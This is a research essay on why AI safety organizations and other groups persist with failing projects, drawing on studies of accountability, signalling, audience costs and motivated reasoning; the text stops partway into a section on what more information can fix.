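Tegmark's division of people into two camps drew objections. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called the framing counterproductive and proposed a different one. A LessWrong commenter was happy to debate the disagreement but disliked Tegmark's title, because they thought it encouraged people to think in terms of sides instead of discussing a specific belief and keeping their identity out of it. Another commenter thought that two incompatible strategies did not imply two groups. They saw many confused people in a complicated field who could still change their minds, and thought that asking them to pick a side made this less likely.

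These worries are about what camps do to other people. Someone whose own camp has stopped them from changing their mind may be unable to report it, because the opposing arguments look weak to them. For example, the poster who had given up on effective altruism had yet to see a good argument that the risk of human extinction from advanced AI is low. The poster may have judged the arguments accurately, but a person would say the same thing if leaving one camp had tied them more closely to the other.

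Other people in the same debate defended taking sides. One argued that if a company's plan would kill everyone, its critics have to say so plainly, and that the habits of discussion that help people find the truth do not always help them survive. A clear identity also has practical advantages. A journalist or legislator knows what a group called PauseAI wants, and people who care about that policy know where to donate. A clear identity can also help a group persist when most people disagree with it. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment the majority was wrong, and the students who had committed themselves on paper resisted it much better. An organization warning about a danger that most experts dismissed would need some of that stubbornness. Deutsch and Gerard thought groups could encourage such resistance in their members by expecting them to express independent judgments.

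How much a group can change may depend on how broadly it defines itself. Kelly found that groups which based a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better after it failed than groups which relied on one person's revelations. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the flood prophecy but went on believing in messages from space. By analogy, an organization that exists to reduce the risks from AI should find it easier to abandon a forecast or campaign than one that exists to promote that forecast or campaign. But a broad identity can protect beliefs that deserve more doubt. Martin was still teaching new students to receive messages from extraterrestrials decades after the saucers failed to arrive.

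## Accountability before and after a decision

AI safety organizations have to explain themselves to funders, boards and members. Expecting questions gives people a reason to think carefully, which ought to help the organizations learn, but someone who has already announced a position may put the same effort into defending it.

Pre-decisional accountability means knowing, before making a judgment, that one will have to explain it. An advocacy group might tell its board in January that it is weighing several campaigns and will explain its choice in March. Post-decisional accountability means having to explain a judgment after committing to it, as when a group has to tell its board why the campaign it launched last year is still the right one.

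### How people respond to an audience

The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed that people's response to accountability depends on what they know about the audience and what they have already said. If they know what the audience thinks and haven't taken a position, they move towards the audience's view, since agreeing is the easiest way to avoid criticism. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they try to anticipate objections from several directions, which makes them more critical of their own ideas. But if they have already committed to a position, they look for reasons they were right, because backing down would look weak.

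*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested these predictions with 325 people. Participants gave their opinions on four political issues: affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. Some answered in confidence. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. They either knew nothing about this person's politics or had learned that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

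Some participants wrote down their thoughts on the issues and then rated each policy. The others rated the policies first, so they had already committed themselves when they wrote down their thoughts. The researchers scored how complex the thoughts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and considered nothing else got a 1. Someone who thought that some crimes deserve death, but also worried about executing an innocent person, got a 3. These were the average scores, along with how liberal the ratings were on another seven-point scale:

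| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People had the most complex thoughts when they had not yet committed themselves and did not know their audience's views. Among people who had already given their ratings, those who expected to explain them had simpler, more one-sided thoughts than those who did not. Commitment alone made no clear difference. People who answered in confidence scored about the same whether they gave their ratings before or after their thoughts.

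People also shifted their views towards those of a liberal or conservative audience, but only if they wrote down their thoughts first. Tetlock and his colleagues, who had expected conformity to be quick and almost automatic, concluded that people had used the time to imagine how their audience saw the issues, and had partly adopted that view. So time to think before a decision may not protect an organization that knows what its funder wants to hear, because its staff may use the time to talk themselves into agreeing.

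The effects were modest, and even the most self-critical group averaged only about 2 out of 7. Complex thinking also isn't necessarily accurate, and the experiment couldn't measure accuracy because questions like whether to abolish the death penalty have no agreed answer. Someone who writes one-sided notes before a debate may just be preparing for it, and may privately have as many doubts as before.

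### When accountability improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in their research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. Before people form a judgment, they must learn that they will have to explain it, and they must not know what the audience thinks. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares about how they reached it, and has a legitimate reason to ask. If the audience seems illegitimate, people may state their views more forcefully or stop making an effort. Tetlock later told Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

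AI safety organizations will rarely meet all of these conditions. Staff at a group that campaigns for a pause know what its donors think, because the donors gave money for a pause. The group's critics might ask harder questions, but staff who suspect them of speaking for the AI industry may not think they deserve an answer.

Even when accountability makes people think harder, their judgments can get worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked undergraduates to predict a student's grades from the number of hours the student studied each week. Some participants also read irrelevant facts, such as how often the student played tennis. Reading these facts made their predictions less extreme, especially when they expected to justify those predictions. How often the student played tennis had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should have changed nothing. Accountable participants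 used more of the information but were no better at telling which of it was useful. Similarly, the director of an AI safety group might collect 20 facts about a campaign for a board meeting and let 18 irrelevant ones distract from the two that show the campaign is failing.

Most of these experiments used students, but a few have tested professionals. In an experiment described by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved their recall and stopped them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. But in *Do the Right Thing*, which simulated a meeting about an advertisement with staff from several agencies, accountability sometimes led people to emphasize information acceptable to the colleagues or clients they answered to, rather than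 the most accurate information.

Two experiments directly tested whether people keep investing in a failing project. Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013), in *The de-escalation of commitment*, found that people did so less if they knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. In a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw, described by Tetlock and colleagues, people put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board. A board that wants to stop a bad project might therefore prolong it by threatening the person in charge.

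### Judging the decision or its result

A board also has to choose whether to judge how a director made a decision (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Suppose a director tests a campaign on a small scale, consults people who oppose it and then launches it, but an unrelated scandal takes over the news and the campaign fails. The board might praise the director if it judges the process, but not if it judges the outcome.

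Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project was failing. One of the most effective was to judge people on how they made their decisions, whereas judging them on results tended to increase their commitment. This makes sense if people want to avoid a bad evaluation. Managers who will be judged on results can only escape blame for a failing project by rescuing it, which tempts them to spend more, while those who will be judged on process can stop the project and still get a good evaluation.

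Making failure less threatening, which gives people less reason to defend themselves, also worked well. So did setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the project missed them, which makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result afterwards.

The accountability findings have not been replicated. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, planned to study how the two kinds of accountability interact. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, but found neither effect. They found neither again in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger form of accountability than Simonson and Staw had used. FORRT's database lists no other attempt to repeat the study. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them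 less loss averse?*, ran two experiments and found no effect of either kind of accountability on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

These failures leave little reason to expect an organization to abandon failing projects sooner just because its board asks about process instead of results. They concerned accountability, so they are not evidence against setting minimum targets or making failure less threatening.

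Process accountability has done better in other experiments, where it led people to search for information more thoroughly and give better-calibrated probabilities. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that these benefits carry over to organizations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what their evaluators considered a good process, so they had to find a method they could defend to anyone. Employees usually do know, because their organization has guidelines or an accepted way of doing things. They can satisfy an evaluator by following even poor guidelines. An AI safety group whose funder always asks for a theory of change will learn to draw a convincing diagram, but may not think harder about whether each step will work.

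The largest test of the two approaches favoured outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Participants answered up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed. All had the same forecasting training. The researchers randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on process, or on an equal mix of the two.

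Half of the process score came from measures that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of those explanations.

The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The difference between individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups was smaller, about 0.02, and appeared mainly on questions asked later in the tournament. People judged on results seem to have gradually learned something the guidelines had not taught them.

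Process accountability did make people better at explaining their forecasts. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes usually improved accuracy, by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from. The mixed group was nearly as persuasive as the process group, and its individual members were about as accurate as those judged on outcomes alone.

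Chang and colleagues also compared people judged on outcomes with people who were not accountable at all. The unaccountable group did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 (lower is better). But the researchers had not assigned people to that group at random, and its members received no feedback on their forecasts, so they may have done worse because they never found out when they were wrong.

An AI safety organization can't copy this tournament for its most important decisions. The forecasters saw about three questions settled each month, each with a clear answer. A group campaigning for a law may get one ambiguous result a year, and a board that judges it on that result will mostly reward luck. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe further problems in discussing intelligence agencies. A correct warning can look wrong because people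 acted on it. If a safety group warns that criminals will misuse an AI model, and the company then fixes the weakness, no misuse occurs and the group seems to have exaggerated. People who are wrong can also claim they were just too early. And people can manipulate the measure. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on yearly earnings growth, changed the timing of shipments to customers, which hurt the company as a whole.

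A funder could still use outcomes to judge the parts of a plan that produce quick, clear results. It might ask a group to forecast how many legislators' offices will agree to a meeting by June, then check the forecast. But it would have to judge the reasoning behind the claim that the meetings will eventually make AI safer.

### The same report at two times

Suppose a small group is choosing between a public campaign for an AI law and private work with the safety staff of AI companies. It gives the campaign a 60% chance of working. As a trial, it contacts 40 legislators' offices, and only three agree to a meeting. If this result is twice as likely if the campaign would fail as if it would work, the group's estimate should fall to 43%. The group's funder asks for five pages on the case for and against the campaign.

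In one version, the request arrives before the group has chosen a strategy, and the funder has not said which it prefers. The writer might have to answer to someone who favors campaigns or someone who doubts them, so the safest report takes both views seriously. The writer should present the trial as bad news, give an estimate near 43%, and ask whether working with companies would be better.

In the other version, the trial and the request are the same, but the group has just announced the campaign to its donors. The writer will probably still mention the three meetings, but will look for explanations, such as that the offices were busy with a budget or the staff making the calls were new. Some of these may be true, but if the writer collects enough of them to treat the trial as uninformative, the estimate stays at 60%. The writer also knows the donors' views by now, so wanting to agree with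 them pushes the writer in the same direction as wanting to defend the announcement.

The evidence for the direction of this difference is stronger than the evidence for its size. Tetlock and colleagues found that people thought more one-sidedly when they expected to explain a commitment they had already made, but did not measure how much anyone's probability estimates changed. Moser and colleagues support the first version more directly, because their participants were deciding whether to continue a troubled project. The failed replications are still a reason to expect small effects, although they were about what evaluators judge rather than when they ask.

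The first version also works only if the funder keeps its preference hidden. If the funder has paid for five campaigns and never for work with companies, the writer can guess what it wants to read.

Warning the group in January that a report will be due in June would not be enough either. In the 1989 experiment, the people who rated the policies first knew beforehand that they would have to explain their ratings. They still became more one-sided, because they committed themselves before writing anything down. The funder would do better to ask for the five pages before the group makes its announcement.

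If it is too late for that, the wording of the request might help a little. Patil and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently when asked to help someone understand their view than when asked to defend it, though they note that researchers have not fully tested this.

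## The reputational cost of backing down

Leaders who know that a project has failed, and who feel no need to prove they were right to start it, can still have a good reason to continue. If stopping would reveal the failure to donors, it could hurt the organization more than finishing the project would.

### When quitting reveals a failure

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut argued in 1989 that what looks like a sunk-cost error can come from a manager's concern for reputation, when the manager knows something about the project that other people don't.

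Suppose projects fail 20% of the time at competent organizations and 60% of the time at incompetent ones. Donors are initially 50% confident that the organization they fund is competent. Its project then fails, but so far only its staff know. If the organization ends the project, donors will work out that it failed. Failure is a third as likely at a competent organization as at an incompetent one, so the odds that this organization is competent fall from 1 to 1/3, and the donors' confidence falls to 25%.

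Suppose also that donors give $2 million multiplied by their confidence. They will give $1 million next year if their confidence stays at 50%, but only $500,000 if it drops to 25%, so quitting costs the organization $500,000. If finishing the failed project would waste $300,000, the organization comes out $200,000 ahead by finishing. Quitting leaves it better off only if finishing would waste more than $500,000.

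Nobody in this example is reasoning badly. The leaders know the project failed, and the donors draw the right conclusion when an organization quits. Donors may even know that organizations hide failures this way. If every organization continues its failed projects, donors learn nothing from seeing a project continue, so their confidence stays at 50%, but it still drops to 25% for any organization that quits. The temptation to hide a failure is greater if all the other organizations honestly quit their failed projects. Donors will then assume that any continuing project has succeeded, and their confidence in it will rise to 67%, which makes hiding a failure worth about $833,000.

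This calculation counts only the organization's own money. Leaders who care about AI risk should also ask what someone else could have done with the wasted $300,000. But they probably think their other projects are valuable and need the $500,000, so caring about the mission may not make them quit.

The incentive disappears if donors will see the result anyway, because their confidence then falls to 25% whether the organization quits or not, and continuing just wastes $300,000. Even if donors have only an 80% chance of learning the result, good or bad, quitting costs just $100,000 on average, and the organization should stop. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) tested this idea experimentally in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* and found that whether one side knew more than the other was a key factor in when people escalated. They see this as good news, because an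 organization can change who knows what.

Donors might instead think better of an organization that quits a failed project, because noticing failure takes some skill. Suppose 20% of competent organizations' projects fail and they notice and quit 90% of those, while 60% of incompetent organizations' projects fail and they notice and quit only 20% of those. Then competent organizations quit 18% of their projects and incompetent ones quit 12%, so seeing an organization quit a project should raise donors' confidence that it is competent from 50% to 60%. The penalty for quitting therefore depends partly on whether donors think incompetent organizations usually admit their failures or usually miss them.

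When someone quits a project, others also draw conclusions about the idea behind it. In an economic model by Dong, one player knows more than another about the prospects of a risky project. If the better-informed player keeps working hard, the other may take this as good news and keep trying too. A group that leads a coalition might continue a campaign it has come to doubt because its allies would treat its departure as strong evidence against the campaign.

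### Whether people trust those who persist

Donors in this example penalize quitting only because it reveals something they didn't know. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, tested what people think of someone who persists when the bad news is already known. They recruited 3,888 Americans for three experiments and analyzed answers from the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

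In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product's development when a competitor launched a better product. The executive either paid to finish the inferior product or cut the company's losses. Participants rated the executive who finished it about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence. The difference in rated ability was smaller (0.18 standard deviations, p = 0.06). Participants also rated the persistent executive as more humorous, so part of the effect may just be a better general impression.

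In the second experiment, participants learned that a stranger had made the same choice as one of these executives, and could then send the stranger part of a small bonus. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the stranger could return some of it. Participants sent 60% of their bonus to strangers who had persisted and 47% to strangers who had quit.

The strangers were fictitious, so the third experiment tested whether persistent people deserve this trust. Participants chose whether to persist or quit, then decided how much of any money they received to give back. Those who had persisted returned 35%, compared with 31% for those who had quit. Persisting need not have made them more generous, because participants made their own choice and more trustworthy people may be more inclined to finish what they start.

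In the third experiment, some participants knew that the other player would see whether they had persisted, and others knew that nobody would. Being observed made no detectable difference, with the odds of persisting 1.05 times as high as in private (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have absorbed how others will judge them and behave accordingly even in private. That could be true, but we would also expect this result if people persisted for reasons unrelated to their reputation.

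The first two experiments suggest that openness may not solve the problem. The participants knew that the competitor had a better product, and they still trusted the executive who carried on. Donors who can see that a campaign is failing might likewise think well of a director who sees it through. But the executive was not spending the participants' money, whereas donors are paying for the campaign. The sums in the trust game were also tiny, and the players had no history together.

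*Pride before the fall* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2017) seems at first to contradict the finding that an audience makes no difference. Its four studies measured overconfidence by asking people general knowledge questions, such as how many days a hen needs to incubate an egg, and comparing their confidence in their answers with their accuracy. Overconfident people were more willing to keep funding a failing investment, but only if they expected others to see and judge their decisions. Across the four studies, overconfidence made no difference among people who decided in private.

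Two of these studies compared public and private decisions, one with 108 students and one with 380 people online. An audience did not increase persistence on average in either study. It seemed to increase persistence among confident people and reduce it among unconfident ones, although in the larger study this pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The two papers therefore agree about the average person, but Ronay and colleagues also cite research in which overconfident people tended to emerge as the leaders of small groups. If the same is true in organizations, the people who run them may be more likely than most to persist because others are watching.

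### Audience costs between states

Dorison and colleagues got their idea from executives in their classes, who defended their decisions to persist by arguing that abandoning a commitment does political harm that economic models miss, especially in diplomacy. Political scientists call this harm audience costs, meaning the support or trust someone loses by backing down from a public commitment.

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis between two governments as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost at home, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

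The reputational cost of backing down can be useful to a leader. If voters would punish an empty threat, leaders will not threaten lightly, so an adversary has more reason to believe them. But *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) explains that leaders who were not willing to fight at the start of a crisis may become willing after making a threat, because backing down would now do more damage to their reputation. If both leaders reach this point before either learns how determined the other is, they can go to war over something that neither originally thought was worth a war.

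Voters might punish a leader who backs down because they think the country's word now counts for less. They may also be judging the leader's competence. The 1998 model in *International Crises and Domestic Politics* assumes that a leader's ability affects how a crisis turns out, so voters treat the outcome as a sign of that ability. Donors in the earlier example reasoned the same way about a failed project.

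Audience costs are hard to find in the historical record even if they exist. The political science blog post Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) points out that the leaders who would suffer most from making an empty threat are the least likely to make one, so the cases we can observe are a biased sample. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, got around this with experiments in opinion surveys. People read about a president who either stayed out of a foreign crisis or threatened to use force and then backed down. They approved less of the president who had made the threat, under a wide range of conditions, and disapproval increased with the level of escalation. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, qualify this last result. Disapproval rose if the president backed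 down after fighting had begun, but Tomz found no evidence that a show of force beforehand made a difference. This does not fit well with the idea that audience costs build up step by step during a crisis.

The basic result has held up in other countries. In early 2023, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* compared the same two kinds of leader using answers from 14,183 people in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Making a threat and backing down reduced approval in all seven countries, by an average of 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. That is about half the 1.36-point drop in the earlier American experiment that the study repeated.

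### What the public is punishing

People who disapprove of an empty threat might dislike the broken word, or they might dislike the threat. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated the two in that earlier American experiment, published in 2016, by adding a leader who made the threat and carried it out. Comparing this leader with one who stayed out shows what people think of threatening and using force, which Kertzer and Brutger called belligerence. Comparing the same leader with one who backed down shows what people think of not following through, which they called inconsistency. These are the changes in approval in their experiment and in some of the countries from the 2023 replication:

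| | Belligerence | Inconsistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, original | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |
| United States, 2023 | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Germany, 2023 | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| Nigeria, 2023 | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| All seven countries, 2023 | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

In the original experiment, about 40% of what looked like punishment for backing down was disapproval of the threat itself. In the replication, people in all seven countries disapproved of a leader who failed to follow through, but they disagreed about belligerence. More hawkish people tended to reward it, less hawkish people tended to punish it, and its average effect could easily be zero.

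Even the inconsistency column mixes dislike of broken promises with support for using force, because the leader who follows through uses force and the leader who backs down does not. Someone who wanted their country to fight would prefer the first leader whatever either had promised. The replication suggests that this matters, since its estimates imply that failing to follow through lowers a leader's rating by about 1.35 points among the most hawkish people and about 0.4 among the least hawkish. The smaller figure is probably closer to a pure dislike of broken promises, because the least hawkish people had little other reason to object to a leader not fighting.

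Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, warning of "grave consequences" without specifying what would happen or when, so it was hard to show that they had bluffed. Voters also cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. No public that wanted peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a minor part in a few crises, but the public in those cases had wanted a hard line from the start. The encyclopedia entry *Audience cost* describes a similar result from a study of a dozen great-power crises, apparently the historian Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study.

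Defenders of the theory can attribute this to the same biased sample. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders avoid empty threats mainly because such threats are bad policy. The historical and experimental findings may not conflict much anyway, because a drop of two-thirds of a point in approval of a hypothetical president could be real and still too small to determine what an actual president does.

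In a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, people punished a president less for backing down if the president said that new information had changed the decision. Bearce and Cook (2015) cite this experiment in describing the evidence for audience costs as mixed. The experiment is one of the more encouraging results for an organization that wants to learn, because it suggests that people will accept evidence as a reason for changing course.

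Snyder and Borghard describe less honest ways to limit the damage. Leaders can say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, that a concession on some other issue made action unnecessary, or that a token gesture fulfilled the threat. An advocacy group could likewise drop a failing campaign for a law and announce that the campaign was always meant to raise awareness. This might protect the group's reputation, but new staff who read the announcement would not learn that the campaign had failed.

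### The audiences of an AI safety organization

An AI safety organization has several audiences, which can punish it in different ways. According to *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals*, a government's exposure to audience costs depends on whether alternative rulers are available and how hard it is to mobilize against the current one. A voter angry about an empty threat has to wait for an election and needs millions of others to agree. Donors can move their money next month without consulting anyone, if another group does similar work. But a small group may get most of its money from two or three funders, and its director can explain a change of strategy to them over the phone.

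Staff can leave too, but they usually know how a project is going. A director who continues a failed project to impress donors may lose the respect of the people working on it. However, staff who took the job because they believed in the strategy may be the people who most want to continue.

Audience costs depend on people finding out what happened. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that this requires a free press, since voters otherwise have no reliable way to learn whether a foreign policy succeeded. Members of an advocacy group often know much less than voters with a free press do, because few journalists follow what happens inside a small nonprofit and most of what members hear about a campaign comes from the group's own newsletter. They might not notice if the group quietly stopped mentioning a position, so backing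 down might do almost no damage to its reputation.

The same ignorance makes it easier to hide a failed project. In the signalling example, the organization continues the project because donors can't see the result. If they could, it would end the project. So when supporters are better informed, an organization gains less by concealing failure but loses more by breaking a promise. An organization that starts publishing its results may find it easier to end a bad programme and harder to retreat from a public pledge.

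Legislators rely on advocacy groups for information. If a group told a legislator's staff in March that a bill was essential and in September that it would do harm, the staff might stop asking for its advice, especially if the legislator had already defended the bill in public. But a legislator who had doubted the bill might trust the group more. Opponents of AI regulation can also quote a reversal for years, and if one AI company weakens its safety policy, a competitor may treat that as permission to do the same.

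The comparison with states is limited because a threat is a promise about what a leader will do, whereas the claim that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe is a claim about the world. A group that stops believing this claim has not broken a promise. The closest match to a threat is an AI company's if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated condition is met, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability. Research on audience costs therefore applies better to companies that retreat from such promises, as critics accused Anthropic of doing when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, than to advocacy groups that change their views.

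A country's voters include both hawks and doves, whereas a pause group's donors mostly agree with it. The group is therefore closer to the few cases where Snyder and Borghard did find audience costs, in which the public already wanted a hard line. If the group came out against a pause, it would probably lose many supporters, mostly because they disagreed with the new position. If it demanded a permanent ban instead, it would be just as inconsistent, but some of the same people might cheer. The group would then find it easier to update toward a ban than against a pause, even if the evidence for each were equally strong.

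### Why the cost is also useful

An organization that would lose nothing by breaking its commitments would struggle to get anyone to believe them. Suppose an AI company promises to delay a new model if tests show it could help people make biological weapons, and the delay would cost $300 million in sales. If the company would lose nothing by breaking the promise, competitors and regulators should expect it to release the model. But if it would lose $500 million because employees and customers would leave, keeping the promise is cheaper, and others can plan on the delay.

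Now suppose the company discovers that the tests were faulty and the model is harmless. The delay would do no good, but breaking the promise would still cost $500 million, so the company delays anyway. If employees and customers forgave changes based on new information and the cost fell to $100 million, the company could act on what it had learned. But then a company with a dangerous model would be tempted to claim that its tests were faulty too.

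If the company had promised only to take "appropriate measures", it could change its plans with little damage to its reputation, but nobody could have relied on the promise. It would help if outsiders could check the evidence. Employees and customers could then forgive a company that changed its plans because its tests really were faulty, and still leave one that falsely claimed they were.

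## How ambiguous results are read to fit a position

A company that blames a bad result on a faulty test may sincerely believe the test was faulty. Most tests have flaws, and people look harder for them when they dislike the result. This is motivated reading, which means interpreting evidence to support a conclusion one wants to keep. People can do this without lying or ignoring the evidence.

Suppose an advocacy group runs advertisements for an AI law in four cities and then polls the residents. Support has risen in two cities and fallen in the other two. The staff look into the falls and find that the samples were small. The samples were just as small in the other two cities, but nobody checks, because the staff expected support to rise. They describe the poll as encouraging in the annual report. A year later, they remember only that polling showed the campaign worked, although the four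 results together didn't show whether it had helped or hurt.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker than arguments they agreed with.

### The death penalty experiment

The best-known demonstration is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and chose 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which method went with which result.

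Students saw each study's result first, then its methods and some criticisms. They rated how well the researchers had conducted it on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, later gave updated versions of the same materials to 118 people online. These were the average ratings:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
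|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |

Both times, each side preferred the study that agreed with it. Rating evidence by whether one likes its conclusion is usually called biased assimilation, and the finding has replicated well.

Lord and his colleagues also asked students how their views had changed after reading both studies. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against, so the same mixed evidence seemed to have increased their disagreement.

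The second finding, polarization, has held up less well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also saw it when people reported how their own views had changed. But according to the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication has found it by measuring people's views before and after. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate views more extreme, but not often. In *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, people again rated arguments according to their existing beliefs but did not polarize afterwards.

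The original experiment also lacked a comparison group, because everyone read the same mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock fixed this by randomly giving 686 people different combinations of studies. Their estimates imply that reading two studies that found deterrence, rather than two that found the opposite, would leave both supporters and opponents about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence. People can therefore learn from unwelcome evidence even when they think it is poor.

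Their views on the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. An organization might likewise accept that a campaign has persuaded fewer people than it hoped, yet hardly change its mind about whether to run it.

### Why ambiguity matters

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. They often give up the conclusion if the evidence against it is strong enough.

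A clear failure therefore leaves little room for motivated reading. If a legislature rejects a bill by 90 votes to 10, the bill's backers will struggle to argue that the vote went well. But if the bill dies in committee after gaining three new sponsors, they can plausibly argue that the campaign is working. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), also reports that motivated reasoning seems especially common when information is ambiguous. Much of the evidence in AI safety is ambiguous. For example, when a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out.

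AI safety organizations also employ many people who are good at building plausible cases, so Kunda's limit may restrain them less. The evidence is mixed. Hutmacher and colleagues cite some studies in which people with better scientific reasoning were less biased, and others in which people used their skill to defend what they already thought.

### Reading both sides and still favouring one

An organization with a failing project might look only for good news, or it might look at everything and judge the good news more favorably. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt tested both possibilities in four experiments using versions of Staw's investment case (*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, 2012).

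A 1987 study with only 12 people per group suggested that people responsible for a failure look for information that defends their decision. But the report they most often chose explained why the company's research had succeeded or failed, which would be useful to anyone deciding what to do next. Schultze and colleagues repeated the study with more students and added reports that plainly defended or criticized the first decision. Students responsible for a failure chose a report defending it 39% of the time, slightly less often than other students.

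In the second experiment, 204 students learned that a project was failing and could read up to six of 12 reports. Half of the reports recommended investing more and half advised against it. Students read nearly six on average and split them almost evenly, whether or not they had made the first decision. Those who had made it read both sides equally even though the researchers, to raise the stakes, had told them that a scientific conference would see their photo and their decisions.

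Bias appeared in how students rated the reports. In the third experiment, 164 students chose four of eight reports and rated each from 0 to 10 on credibility, relevance and the author's expertise. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had made no decision. Students who had inherited the project agreed with these neutral readers, but those who had started it leaned 0.4 points towards the reports that favoured investing. Students who had started the project also invested €11.5 million of a possible €20 million, compared with €8.7 million for those who had inherited it. The biased ratings statistically accounted for about a third of this difference.

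In the last experiment, 204 students each read four reports, two in favour of investing and two against. The researchers varied whether the reports on each side were well argued or deliberately bad. One bad report recommended investing after discussing the Mongolian and Tibetan markets. The ratings of students who had started the project and those who had inherited it differed by about half a point, which accounted for a little over a third of the gap in investment. This time, most of the difference came from the students who had inherited the project. They leaned further towards withdrawing than neutral readers did, while those who had started it showed no detectable bias. Schultze and colleagues suggest that their neutral readers may have slightly overrated the reports against investing. If they did not, people who inherit a project may be the biased ones, like the poker players who quit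 too early when they had not placed the first bets.

Well-argued reports changed how much students invested, so the students were taking the reports seriously. But biased ratings may not have caused the extra investment, because students who already wanted to invest may have adjusted their ratings to match.

### What more information can fix

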